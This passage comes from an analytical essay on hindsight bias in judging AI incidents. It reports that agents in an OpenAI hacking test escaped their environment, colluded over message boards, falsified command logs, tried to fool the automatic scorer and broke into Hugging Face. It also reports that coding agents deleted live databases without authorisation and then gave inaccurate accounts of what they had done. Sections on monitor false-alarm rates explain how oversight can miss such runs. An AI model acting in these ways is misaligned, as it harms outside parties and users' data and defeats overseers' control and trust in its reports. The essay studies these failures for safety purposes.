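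The argument holds without those figures. On 27 June responders knew that agents were using a message board and moving through the network, and they advised that the test could continue. Other parts of the timeline need smaller corrections. Its heading for that day describes the alert as "overridden", although responders investigated it before giving that advice. Nguyen and colleagues also count roughly nine weeks between the first observation and the end of the experiments, but that period runs until 29 July, when OpenAI shut down the last copy of the model, well after the break-in. OpenAI had about six and a half weeks to prevent the harm after the May observation, 14 days after the June alert and 6 days after the discovery on 5 July.

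They note that OpenAI researchers told a security conference in August that attackers would soon deploy groups of agents. That warning came too late to show what was foreseeable, because the researchers had by then seen their own agents do it. What people had written or done before July would be better evidence.

Some of that evidence is public. Anthropic disclosed in April that one of its models had got out of its test environment, which a researcher learned from an email the model sent. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that a simulated user had told the model to break out and that it did not go on to attack anybody else. Researchers had also known for a decade that models find unintended ways to score well on tasks. ExploitGym's makers had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible, and before the incident 198 had not been solved by any OpenAI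 model. Agents got stuck on those 198 tasks, which were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that came up on the July message board. In Dekker's terms, the number of unsolved tasks was available, but there is no sign that anybody had connected it with the risk that a model would break out.

Dated warnings from inside OpenAI would be stronger evidence, but they are harder to find. IAPS mentions media reports suggesting that somebody warned OpenAI that its training approach could lead to incidents like this one, but gives no date. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, Toner (2026) calls it an "open secret" among AI developers that such an incident was coming. Toner, who served on OpenAI's board, may well be right, but her article appeared a week after OpenAI admitted its part. By then people may misremember their own forecasts, as they did after Nixon's trips. The anonymous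 employee who told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" internally also spoke after the break-in, though OpenAI's records could confirm those earlier incidents.

Nguyen and colleagues consider it significant that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and says they mishandled sensitive information, which ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports as a "breach of trust". The dismissals came months after the intrusion and are not themselves evidence that anyone had warned of it.

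Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, published a list of what had surprised her. According to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, she had not expected so many agents or so many message boards. She also had not expected agents to end their own runs early to help the others, or to falsify records of their commands. She had assumed that the purpose of the attack was to get the answers to the test, but the agents already had a way to produce those. Most of them were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

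Cotra, a specialist in AI risk, did not foresee hundreds of agents cooperating, even after OpenAI had announced the break-in. Her admission of surprise deserves some weight, because hindsight bias makes past events seem more predictable than they were, and it suggests that an on-call engineer in June could hardly have foreseen the cooperation. But Cotra started with OpenAI's short public statement, whereas the engineers had seen the message board. She was also surprised by how the agents went about it. It was much less surprising that agents in a hacking test might reach the internet and interfere with somebody else's computers, since agents had already reached the internet in May. A company can be at fault for failing to guard against that general danger even if nobody could have predicted the form it took.

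The early explanation of the agents' motive was convincing but wrong. For about a month, journalists and commentators repeated that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, acknowledged making this mistake since the attack began. The explanation was simple, it fitted what people knew about cheating models, and OpenAI had offered it.

### The alerts that led to nothing

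ExploitGym tasks require agents to attack software, so they should set off security tools more often than ordinary work does. Whether the alert of 27 June deserved a stronger response depends on how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless, a number OpenAI has not published.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that in the previous six months the company's tools had reported 400 port sweeps in the research environment. Responders had traced 20 of these to agents using shared services to get around network limits, and in one of those 20 they had found agents with administrator control of a server. None of the 400 had led to harm outside the company. Laplace's rule, which also gave the clerk's one-in-forty chance of fraud, gives an estimate of how likely the next alert of each kind is to lead to such harm. The last column assumes that a break-in at another company costs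 $2 million.

| Earlier alerts that count as similar | How many, all harmless | Estimated chance that the next one leads to harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any port sweep | 400 | 1 in 402 | about $5,000 |
| A port sweep by agents getting around network limits | 20 | 1 in 22 | about $91,000 |
| Agents in administrator control of a server | 1 | 1 in 3 | about $667,000 |

If pausing the test costs $20,000, the on-call staff were right to let it run under the first count and wrong under the second. The second count is the fair one for judging them, because responders knew on 27 June that the agents were moving through the network. The third would be unfair, because they did not yet know about the server takeover. The third count is the right one for judging the decision to restart on 7 July, although an estimate from a single earlier case is very uncertain.

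Telling another team costs far less than pausing a test. If it takes an hour of somebody's time, worth perhaps $200, it was worth doing by any of these counts. This is the strongest criticism of what happened in June because it does not depend on which alerts were similar. If the leaders who handled the outage had known what the on-call staff knew about the message board, they would have had better reason to look for a new board after the rebuild. The employees of 27 June may have written a full report that had no effect, in which case the criticism applies to the company's procedures rather than to them.

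A count of harmless alerts can also mislead because it may combine false alarms with near misses. The clerk's 39 earlier warnings were false alarms, and each made fraud seem less likely. An agent that escapes but harms nobody is a near miss, and it shows that the barrier fails, as the eroded rings showed on shuttle flights that landed safely. The anonymous employee told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before and that the company always tried to patch them. If many of the earlier alerts were real escapes, the on-call staff may have had good reason to treat another one as routine, but their managers also had reason to worry that escapes were happening so often.

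Old alerts also become a worse guide as the models improve. The model that did most of the damage was new, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Even 400 harmless alerts from weaker models would be weak evidence about how it would behave, just as shuttle launches in mild weather were weak evidence about a launch in freezing weather.

OpenAI could check the June decision with the same blind grading as the clerk's, by asking other on-call engineers which of that month's tests they would stop. It would have to change the names and some of the details, because most engineers in the field will have heard of the Hugging Face incident. Without that comparison, the closest substitute is the record of other companies. According to Axios, Anthropic and Meta have both said since July that their models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests. That suggests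 that OpenAI's on-call staff were not unusually careless, though it would not excuse a failing on their part.

Government inquiries may obtain the numbers. By 3 November, according to Nguyen and colleagues, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general, and the attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida were among those looking into the incident. Alabama issued a subpoena in August, and The Next Web reported that 15 states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents. Without such orders, OpenAI has no duty to publish its near misses. Booth notes that the new safety laws in California and New York require companies to disclose an incident only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in property damage.

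Investigators also know the outcome, which will affect what they ask for. If they request every document about the Hugging Face incident, they will get the warnings that came true and none of the others. To judge the alert of 27 June, they would also need the alerts that the same tools raised that spring, how responders classified each one, and what happened to the tests that responders allowed to continue. For the May observation, the most useful document would be whatever the internal team wrote at the time, with its date and recipients.

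### Safeguards tested on the runs that went wrong

OpenAI has said that several of its safeguards would have caught the agents. To assess those statements, a reader needs to know how often the safeguards raise an alarm when nothing is wrong, but OpenAI gave no false-alarm rate in either the technical report or the blog post.

OpenAI's strongest statement is that the current version of its software for reading models' reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Since the incident, OpenAI has expanded that system and used what it learned to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour. A monitor adjusted after studying a particular failure should be expected to recognise that failure, but that does not show how well it would recognise the next one, which may look different.

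A monitor that flags every run will never miss a failure, so catching the known failure is easy if false alarms don't matter. Even a monitor with a low error rate can produce many false alarms when agents take many steps. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reports tests of a detector that checks each action an agent takes for leaks. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless actions, 59% of the agents' runs contained at least one flagged action. A stricter threshold flagged about one in a thousand actions by agents that had refused to leak, but by the time of the first leak it had caught only 26% of the runs that contained one.

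In July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. In an example that again uses invented numbers, OpenAI runs 30,000 agents in an ordinary week, 10 of them do something dangerous, and the monitor catches 9.

| Share of harmless runs that the monitor flags | False alarms in a week | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | about 1 in 68 |
| 0.1% | 30 | about 1 in 4 |
| 0.01% | 3 | 3 in 4 |

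The monitor catches the same share of dangerous runs in every row, and a test on the incident's own runs can measure only that share. About 700 agents joined the attack in the week of the break-in. With so many dangerous runs, even a monitor that flags 2% of harmless runs would have raised about as many real alarms as false ones and looked impressive. In an ordinary week, its staff would investigate 67 false alarms for each real one, and they would probably come to treat alarms as the clerk treated hers.

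OpenAI uses a second model, called auto-review, to check risky actions before an agent carries them out. OpenAI reported from preliminary experiments that auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. But those runs came from the incident, so the result doesn't show how often auto-review would flag harmless actions. Useful comparisons would include the actions of the agents that "walked away" from the message board and ordinary runs in which agents tried to solve their tasks honestly.

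OpenAI also wrote that the filters it uses to block dangerous hacking requests from customers would have flagged the ExploitGym runs as unsafe. This is almost certainly true, but it is little evidence that the filters would have detected an escape. ExploitGym tasks require working attacks on software, so the filters would also flag an agent that did exactly what OpenAI wanted. OpenAI had switched them off for that reason.

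After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It found that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software that customers get. The result does not depend on an alarm tuned afterwards, because it compares the same behaviour under two conditions. The test still targets the kind of failure that OpenAI already knew about.

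OpenAI also reviewed millions of past runs and reported that cheating, probing of forbidden systems and the more serious kinds of unauthorised messages between agents had all increased during training. It had first improved the search's recall, which is the share of relevant cases that a search finds, with what it calls the benefit of hindsight. The increase is probably real if OpenAI applied the same search to the early and late runs, because a search that is too sensitive would inflate both. The absolute rates are less reliable, since better recall often brings more false positives. It would help to know how often a person agreed with the search in a random sample of flagged runs. Staff could not see the increase in this form in June, because nobody had yet written the search that found it, and OpenAI wrote that search knowing what to look for.

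The alert of 27 June came 14 days before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and the discovery on 5 July came 6 days before. An extra day's notice from one more page would have helped only if the security team had treated it differently. OpenAI seems to recognise this, because it has also changed what responders must do. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false positive, they should now pause the activity.

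This rule would probably have helped on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. This estimate assumes that staff would have rated the alert as severe, but it does not depend on OpenAI's later improvements to its monitor, because the alert was raised that day. The rule might also have reversed the advice of 27 June. Staff correctly judged that alert to be true, since agents were sweeping the network, but they considered the activity tolerable. The new rule leaves less room for that judgment.

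How much the rule would disrupt work depends on the false-alarm rate, which OpenAI has not published. If responders can dismiss nine out of ten false alarms within half an hour, the company in the invented example would pause work 60 times a week at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 3 times a week at 0.1%. Researchers would put up with 3 pauses a week, but if there were 60, somebody would soon propose raising the threshold for a severe alert, and the next warning like the one in June might fall below it.

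False alarms are not especially hard to measure. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitors notice decisions by an agent that its user ought to hear about. The main test used only samples that contained such decisions, so the researchers added 50 samples without one to each of three sets of 50 with one. On one set, a monitor running on the model GLM-5.3 flagged 46% of the samples with such a decision and 36% of those without. It could barely tell the two kinds apart, which the first figure alone would not show. With the researchers' improved method, the figures were 54% and 16%. OpenAI could run the same kind of test on ordinary runs from the spring, since it has already searched millions of old ones.

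## Coding agents that deleted live data, and the people who gave them access

OpenAI's on-call staff had to judge one unusual alert. Many coding agents ask permission before they run a command, so developers who use them may make a smaller judgement of the same kind dozens of times a day. When an approved command destroys a live system, the log seems to show that a person let it happen. Most such incidents become public through a single angry post, but a few are better documented.

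### How a course platform disappeared

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses in data engineering. On 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted the system behind the courses, including a database with two and a half years of students' work. Grigorev used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems. Terraform keeps a state file, which lists everything it has created, and its "destroy" command deletes whatever is on the list. His own account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, gives this sequence:

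1. Grigorev asked the agent to add a new website to the setup that already ran the courses. The agent advised keeping the two apart, but he wanted to save $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed laptops and left the state file on the old one. With an empty list, Terraform began to build a second copy of everything. He noticed how many resources it was creating and stopped it.
3. He told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those.
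4. Meanwhile he copied the old state file across and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent put it in place of the current one, which he did not notice.
5. The agent wrote that it could not finish the deletions one by one and that "destroy" would be "cleaner and simpler". He let it go ahead, and Terraform deleted the live system.

A reviewer who reads the log backwards from the deletion sees that the file was swapped just before the destructive command, so letting the command run looks reckless. But Grigorev thought the list contained only duplicates, in which case the agent's suggestion would have been sensible. He wrote that it "looked logical".

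He still made mistakes that a reviewer could criticise without knowing the outcome. He rejected good advice in order to save at most $120 a year. He had learned within the previous hour that Terraform's list did not match the real system, so he had reason to spend a minute or two reading the list before deleting everything on it.

His accounts of the decisive moment differ a little. In his post, he writes that he "didn't stop the agent". In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he recalls agreeing with the suggestion and thinking "Let's nuke it". He also recalls telling the agent to show him a list before it deleted any duplicates, which the post does not mention. Only the transcript could settle what he said. He had switched off the agent's permission requests, so the log might contain no approval and show only that he did not interrupt.

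Amazon Web Services (AWS), which hosted the database, had deleted the automatic backups along with it. Its support staff found a hidden copy and restored the data a day later. If they had not found one, Grigorev's decisions would have been no worse, but readers would probably have judged them more harshly.

### How often people approve

Leaving the permission requests on might not have saved him. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accept 93% of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% and reported that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests turned off.

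If one permission request in a thousand is dangerous, a perfectly careful user approves 99.9% of requests, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To measure care directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work through coding sessions and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

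Anthropic used the result to promote its own alternative, an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a practice environment, where a deletion would have done them no harm, so developers guarding their own data may do better. But the low stakes can't explain why testers caught fewer commands as the session went on, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

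These figures make an approval weak evidence about the person who gave it. If 83% of people approve a dangerous command when fresh and 95% do after 50 requests, they are only about 1.14 times as likely to approve it when worn down. Most professionals approved the command, so a developer who did the same would pass the substitution test.

Careful reading also takes time. A developer who gets 100 requests a day and reads each for 30 seconds spends 50 minutes on them, and nearly all are harmless, while the reviewer reads only one.

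Users push back more when the agent presents a whole plan, rejecting 39% of plans. Some of those rejections probably reflect preferences about how the software should work rather than caution. Still, Grigorev's evening fits the pattern, since he caught the problem when he saw a long list of planned resources but missed it when it was one file operation among many.

An approval may also cover less than it seems to. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automatic check had let through, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. One user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, which did not authorise it to overwrite the code's shared history. A person reading a log can make the same mistake. Grigorev's instruction to delete duplicates did not authorise the agent to delete whatever the state file listed.

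### Deletions that nobody approved

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should change nothing without permission. The agent then deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

The freeze was only an instruction. According to SaaStr, Replit gave users no way to enforce one, and Lemkin had unknowingly given the agent access to live data because he had not realised that the test and live versions of his app shared one database.

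SaaStr says Lemkin warned the agent eleven times in capital letters during the freeze. But The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his remark about the eleven warnings just after describing a different fault, in which the agent had created a database of fictional people. The difference affects how to judge Lemkin, because if the agent had already ignored ten warnings about the freeze before it deleted the data, he had good reason to doubt that an eleventh would work.

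Nobody approved the deletion at PocketOS either. The company makes software for car-rental firms, and on 24 April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted its live database. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found that some login details did not match. It searched for other credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. The deletion took nine seconds, and the volume held both the live data and the backups.

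Jer Crane, the founder, had created the token to manage web domains and says he did not know it could also delete data. He wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied for Railway that narrower tokens did exist, though the company had not made it obvious which one to choose. Both seem partly right. Railway offered tokens for a single project or environment, but Abdelwahab describes none that could only change domains. A narrower token for the live site might therefore still have allowed the agent to delete the live data.

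Crane called the loss "inevitable" given the two vendors' failures, a belief that Roese and Vohs place at the middle level of hindsight bias. Other Railway customers presumably had equally powerful tokens and did not lose their data. Knowing how many of them let agents work near such tokens would show how likely the loss was. Railway later recovered all of PocketOS's data. It also now lets customers undo a deletion made through its programming interface for 48 hours, as they already could on its website.

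### What an agent writes when asked why

When Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion, it replied that it had guessed, without checking, that only the test environment would be affected, and that it had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presented this as a written confession. In a FreeBSD forum discussion of his post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, one user objected that a model that predicts text cannot confess anything. Another thought "confess" was a fair word for output that listed the broken rules.

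The reply is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question that made clear something had gone badly wrong. Like Fischhoff's readers, the model already had information about the outcome.

Parts of the reply can be checked against the log, such as the statement that nobody had asked for a deletion. Others go further than the evidence. The agent quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a program that tracks versions of code, and said the deletion broke it, but deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent also said it "guessed", but the log may not record how it decided. Crane published the command and the later explanation, but nothing the agent wrote just before it acted.

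The Replit agent's statements were worse. It told Lemkin that he could not restore the database, but he then did. It also wrote that it had panicked when its database queries came back empty, and SaaStr's account repeats this as part of the cause. The agent was wrong about the restore function, which was easy to check, so there is little reason to trust its description of an inner state. Lemkin told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory documentation described the restore function, including for databases.

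Researchers have found the same weakness in experiments. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always "A". This pulled models towards "A" on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints to questions. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Newer models may do better, but the study shows that even reasoning written before an answer can leave out what produced that answer.

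*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) reports the experiment closest to Crane's question. Lindsey and colleagues traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. Internally, one path estimated the size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done this, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. That is a plausible account of how people add, but it did not match the model's own method.

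Anthropic designed its automatic check to read the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's comments, because an agent can give persuasive reasons for a bad action. The check performed worse on a test set of 52 real cases when it also read the comments and the results of commands. A human reviewer could similarly compare the commands with the user's instructions before reading the agent's explanation.

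A company could also test how much an agent's confession depends on the outcome by giving a fresh copy of the model the same record up to the deletion, adding that the volume turned out to be disposable, and asking why the agent deleted it. If the copy describes the deletion as sensible tidying, the original confession mostly reflected the bad result. Agents will probably keep making such apologies. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that an agent running Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a live database for a test one. The headline quotes the agent as saying, "The database has been destroyed. I am to blame."

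### Amazon and "user error"

In December 2025 an AWS service that helps customers track their spending failed in one region in mainland China. The Financial Times and Amazon gave different accounts of the cause.

The newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter, according to GeekWire's summary. Engineers had let Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. A senior AWS employee said AI tools had caused two recent outages, both "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent work without intervention.

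Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. Amazon called the report of a second AWS outage "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the second event happened elsewhere in Amazon.

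The two versions of the December outage are compatible. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and the newspaper's account does not rule out an overly broad access role. The role made the deletion possible, and the agent chose to delete. Gizmodo accepted that a person could have made the same error but noted that an agent made this one. Amazon could show how much the agent mattered by comparing how often Kiro and engineers with similar access delete a live environment to fix a fault.

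The employee said "entirely foreseeable" after the outages, so that claim needs evidence too. A dated message from before December would support it, as would a record of earlier occasions when Kiro proposed a deletion and an engineer refused.

Amazon gave a similar explanation in March 2026, after outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that the cause was unrelated to AI, and that its systems had let a "user error" spread further than it should have. CNBC reported that an internal document had first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and that this reference was removed before a meeting about the outages (cited in Nolan, 2026, *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*). Whoever removed it may have been correcting a mistake or hiding an embarrassing cause. We can't tell which from the earlier draft, because its writers also knew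 about the outages.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish introduced an idea that seems to fit Amazon's wording. A moral crumple zone is a human operator who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over what happened. The blame placed on the operator protects the technology, much as the part of a car that collapses in a crash protects the driver. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to cope with a situation they did not understand.

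The idea predicts that people with little control will take much of the blame. The incidents support it only in part:

| Incident | What the nearest person controlled | What that person did not control or know | How people divided the blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataTalks.Club | The shared setup, the permission settings and the chance to stop the command | That AWS would delete the backups too | Grigorev blamed himself, and Tom's Hardware blamed "improper supervision" |
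| Replit | The instructions to the agent | That the test and live apps shared a database, and that nothing enforced the freeze | Replit's chief executive called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised changes |
| PocketOS | Where the company kept its token and backups | That the token could delete data | Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, while many online commentators blamed him |
| AWS | Probably whether Kiro worked unsupervised | Possibly how broad the engineer's role was | Amazon blamed user error, while the newspaper's sources pointed to the unsupervised agent |

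Grigorev had the most control and accepted the most blame, which is how responsibility should work. He set up the system, chose the agent's permissions and supervised it, so his taking the blame did not shield a manager. He also told Rootly that the underlying problem was a process that let the agent reach live data. Lemkin had much less control, and the vendor publicly accepted that its product had failed.

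PocketOS is a closer match. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) takes its title from the online view that the loss was entirely Crane's fault. One forum user asked who gives an agent enough control to delete vital data and all the backups. That question assumes Crane knew he had given the agent that much control. It is fairer to ask whether he should have kept an independent backup, since that is old advice he could have followed without knowing what the token could do.

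Amazon sells Kiro, so calling the AWS outage a user error protects its own product. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use and tracked adoption closely. The unnamed engineer has given no public account, and Amazon has not said who assigned the overly broad role. Yet the company responded by requiring peer review for access to live systems, which treats the outage as a failure of procedure as well as of one person.

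Four incidents cannot show how common the pattern is, and the way they became public probably hides it. Grigorev, Lemkin and Crane run their own organisations and could publish their side. An employee blamed for an agent's mistake inside a company does not have that freedom, and outsiders may never hear of the case.

Experiments give some support to Elish's idea. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, asked people about imagined crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one made an error, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, people blamed the machine less than the human. This is roughly the situation when a coding agent proposes a bad command and a developer lets it run. However, the experiments used hypothetical fatal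 car crashes, and participants saw no company statement encouraging them to blame the driver.

Being present is also not enough to give a person control. Grigorev could have read a list of what the command would delete. A developer can in principle refuse a sixtieth permission request, but Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in 20 at that stage. If clerks in the payment case stopped forged invoices no more often, the company could not treat the clerk's approval as a safeguard, and it would have weak grounds for reprimanding her over the forged invoice that got through.

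## AI models that diagnose failed agent runs

An agent's own explanation of a failure is weak evidence, as the "confession" at PocketOS showed, and a person who reviews the log may have to read dozens of steps. Researchers have therefore tried giving the log to a separate AI model. They usually give the model the whole run, tell it that the run failed, and ask it to name the decisive step, the one at which a different action would have led to success. Like the reviewer of the payment case, the model starts with the outcome and has to find a fault in the run.

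### Agreeing on which step was decisive

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) sets up the task with Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several agents work together to answer questions, for example by browsing the web. Under the paper's definition, a mistaken action is decisive if the run would have succeeded with that action and all later ones made correct and the earlier ones left unchanged. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the decisive one.

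Three specialists spent 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled disagreements by discussion. They did not rerun anything, so each label is a judgement about what would have happened, made by people who already knew the run had failed.

The best method for naming the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of runs, but the best for naming the decisive step was right in only 14.2%. Models that read the whole log at once did best at naming the agent. Models that read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake were usually better at naming the step. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding one detail in a long text. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy was close to zero. Most of these results come from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and later methods have done better.

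Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) use a different definition in *AGENTRX*, a successor to Who&When. For each of 170 failed runs, they marked every failure and then chose the earliest one from which the agent never recovered. In 44 runs of a single system they marked 295 failures, nearly seven per run. One of those runs has a different label in Who&When. After the step labelled there, the agents recovered by using another agent to read the file. The run became hopeless only later, after an error about a file that an agent had made up.

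Two careful teams can read the same log correctly and blame different steps because they define a decisive mistake differently. If a definition has the reader imagine that every later action is also correct, an early mistake can count as decisive even though the agents overcame it.

### A rule that reads nothing

In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) tested a rule that ignores the log and always attributes the failure to the same position, such as the last step. They used Who&When and their own collection of runs, in which agents handle customers' requests for a simulated shop or airline.

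| Failed runs | Best rule that ignores the log | Accuracy of that rule | Accuracy of a method that used the run's content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, small Llama agent | Name the last step | 96% | 12% |
| Airline, small Llama agent | Name the last step | 88% | 53% |
| Airline, large Llama agent | Name the last step | 67% | 31% |
| Airline, Qwen agent | Name the last step | 15% | 32% |
| Who&When, system built by hand | Name the last step | 12% | 17% (28% for the best published method) |
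| Who&When, automatically generated systems | Name the first step | 16% | 30% (52% for the best published method) |

The rule is right 67% to 96% of the time only on the three sets of runs by Llama agents. Most of those agents failed by giving up and handing the customer over to a person. Giving up does not make the goal unreachable, so these runs have no decisive step in the strict sense. By convention, the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, and that point is nearly always at the end of the run.

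Naagarajan and Streif also looked for steps that actually made success impossible. They replayed each run up to every point and checked whether the correct actions could still have reached the goal. Only 66 of 596 failures contained such a step, and on those the last-step rule did about as well as chance. The share of failures with such a step varied widely by agent and task. For the same agent, it was 2% on shop tasks and 36% on airline tasks, while for a GPT-4.1 agent on telephone company tasks it was 87%.

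An AI judge can also score low because it uses a different definition of the decisive point than the one used for the labels. One judge agreed with the labels on 41% of the small Llama agent's airline runs and 5% of the large one's. After the researchers told it that the point where the agent gives up counts as decisive, agreement rose to 85% and 31%. Dekker believes that an investigator chooses where an accident starts, and in these tests the researchers chose where the failure started before any model read the log.

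A model that has to name one decisive step will name one even if the run has none. In the payment run, a rule of always naming the last human act would pick out the clerk's click regardless of what she knew.

### The same faults in runs that succeeded

A model that reads only failed runs can't distinguish the causes of a failure from things agents also do in successful runs. Similarly, in a talk on incident response, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes AI as excellent at reading logs but still poor at separating causation from correlation (Palcuie 2026, in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*).

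Some supposed causes of failure are also common in successful runs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) cites a study of 150 runs in which Cemri and colleagues sorted failures into 14 kinds. The study reported that verification failures, where agents do not properly check their work, "appear frequently even in successful runs".

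*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examines 24 pieces of AI reasoning that contained an error but reached the right answer. In eight, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea that it did not use. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the conclusion. The argument itself failed in only two cases, where the model reached the right answer by luck. If the 24 answers had been wrong, a reviewer looking for a cause would have found an error in the reasoning behind each one.

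Researchers can guard against this by including runs without the fault. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests AI judges on runs constructed so that any faults are known, and counts an alarm about a clean run as a false alarm. The method in *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) keeps an explanation only if the evidence for it distinguishes failed runs from successful ones. The forged invoice would pass that test as an explanation of the theft, but the clerk's click would not, because she had clicked the same way in 39 runs that ended well.

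### Telling an AI judge how the run ended

Nakayashiki, whose own experiment appears below, cites a 2024 study in which Almeida and colleagues tested language models by repeating an earlier experiment on how hindsight affects judgments of legal responsibility. Hindsight affected the models' judgments much more than people's. Newer experiments test AI judges on agents' work.

In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model rate the same 1,255 agent runs with and without a report of the result. In each run, an agent had to write a test that would fail while a known bug was in a program and pass once the bug was fixed, without seeing the fix. Only 208 of the runs produced such a test.

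The judge, a Qwen model, first rated the quality of each agent's work from the log alone. The researchers compared its ratings with the hidden standard, using a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that every good run was rated above every bad one. The ratings scored 0.728, and the score rose to 0.831 when the judge also learned whether the submitted test had run and failed on the faulty program. Showing it the actual bug fix instead made no clear difference (0.744).

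The judge was mostly right to use the result, because it was evidence about the work, just as a patient's death is evidence about a doctor's work. The submitted test ran and failed in 722 runs, including all 208 with a good test. Rating those 722 runs high and the rest low, without reading any logs, would have scored about 0.75.

Yan and colleagues warn that a score from a judge who knows the result does not measure the same thing as a score from a judge who does not. The experiment did not test whether the judge showed outcome bias.

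An AI judge can also accept a false claim that a run went badly. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes two judges that checked whether an agent had moved a database correctly. Both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, but one had also read a false note from a supposed expert. That judge failed the run with a score of 0.70, while the other gave it 0.99. This is a single example, but every model that diagnoses a failed run starts from a similar statement that something went wrong. Researchers could test the effect as Fischhoff did with his false endings, by telling a model that a successful run had failed and seeing which step it blamed.

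### Lessons drawn from bad luck

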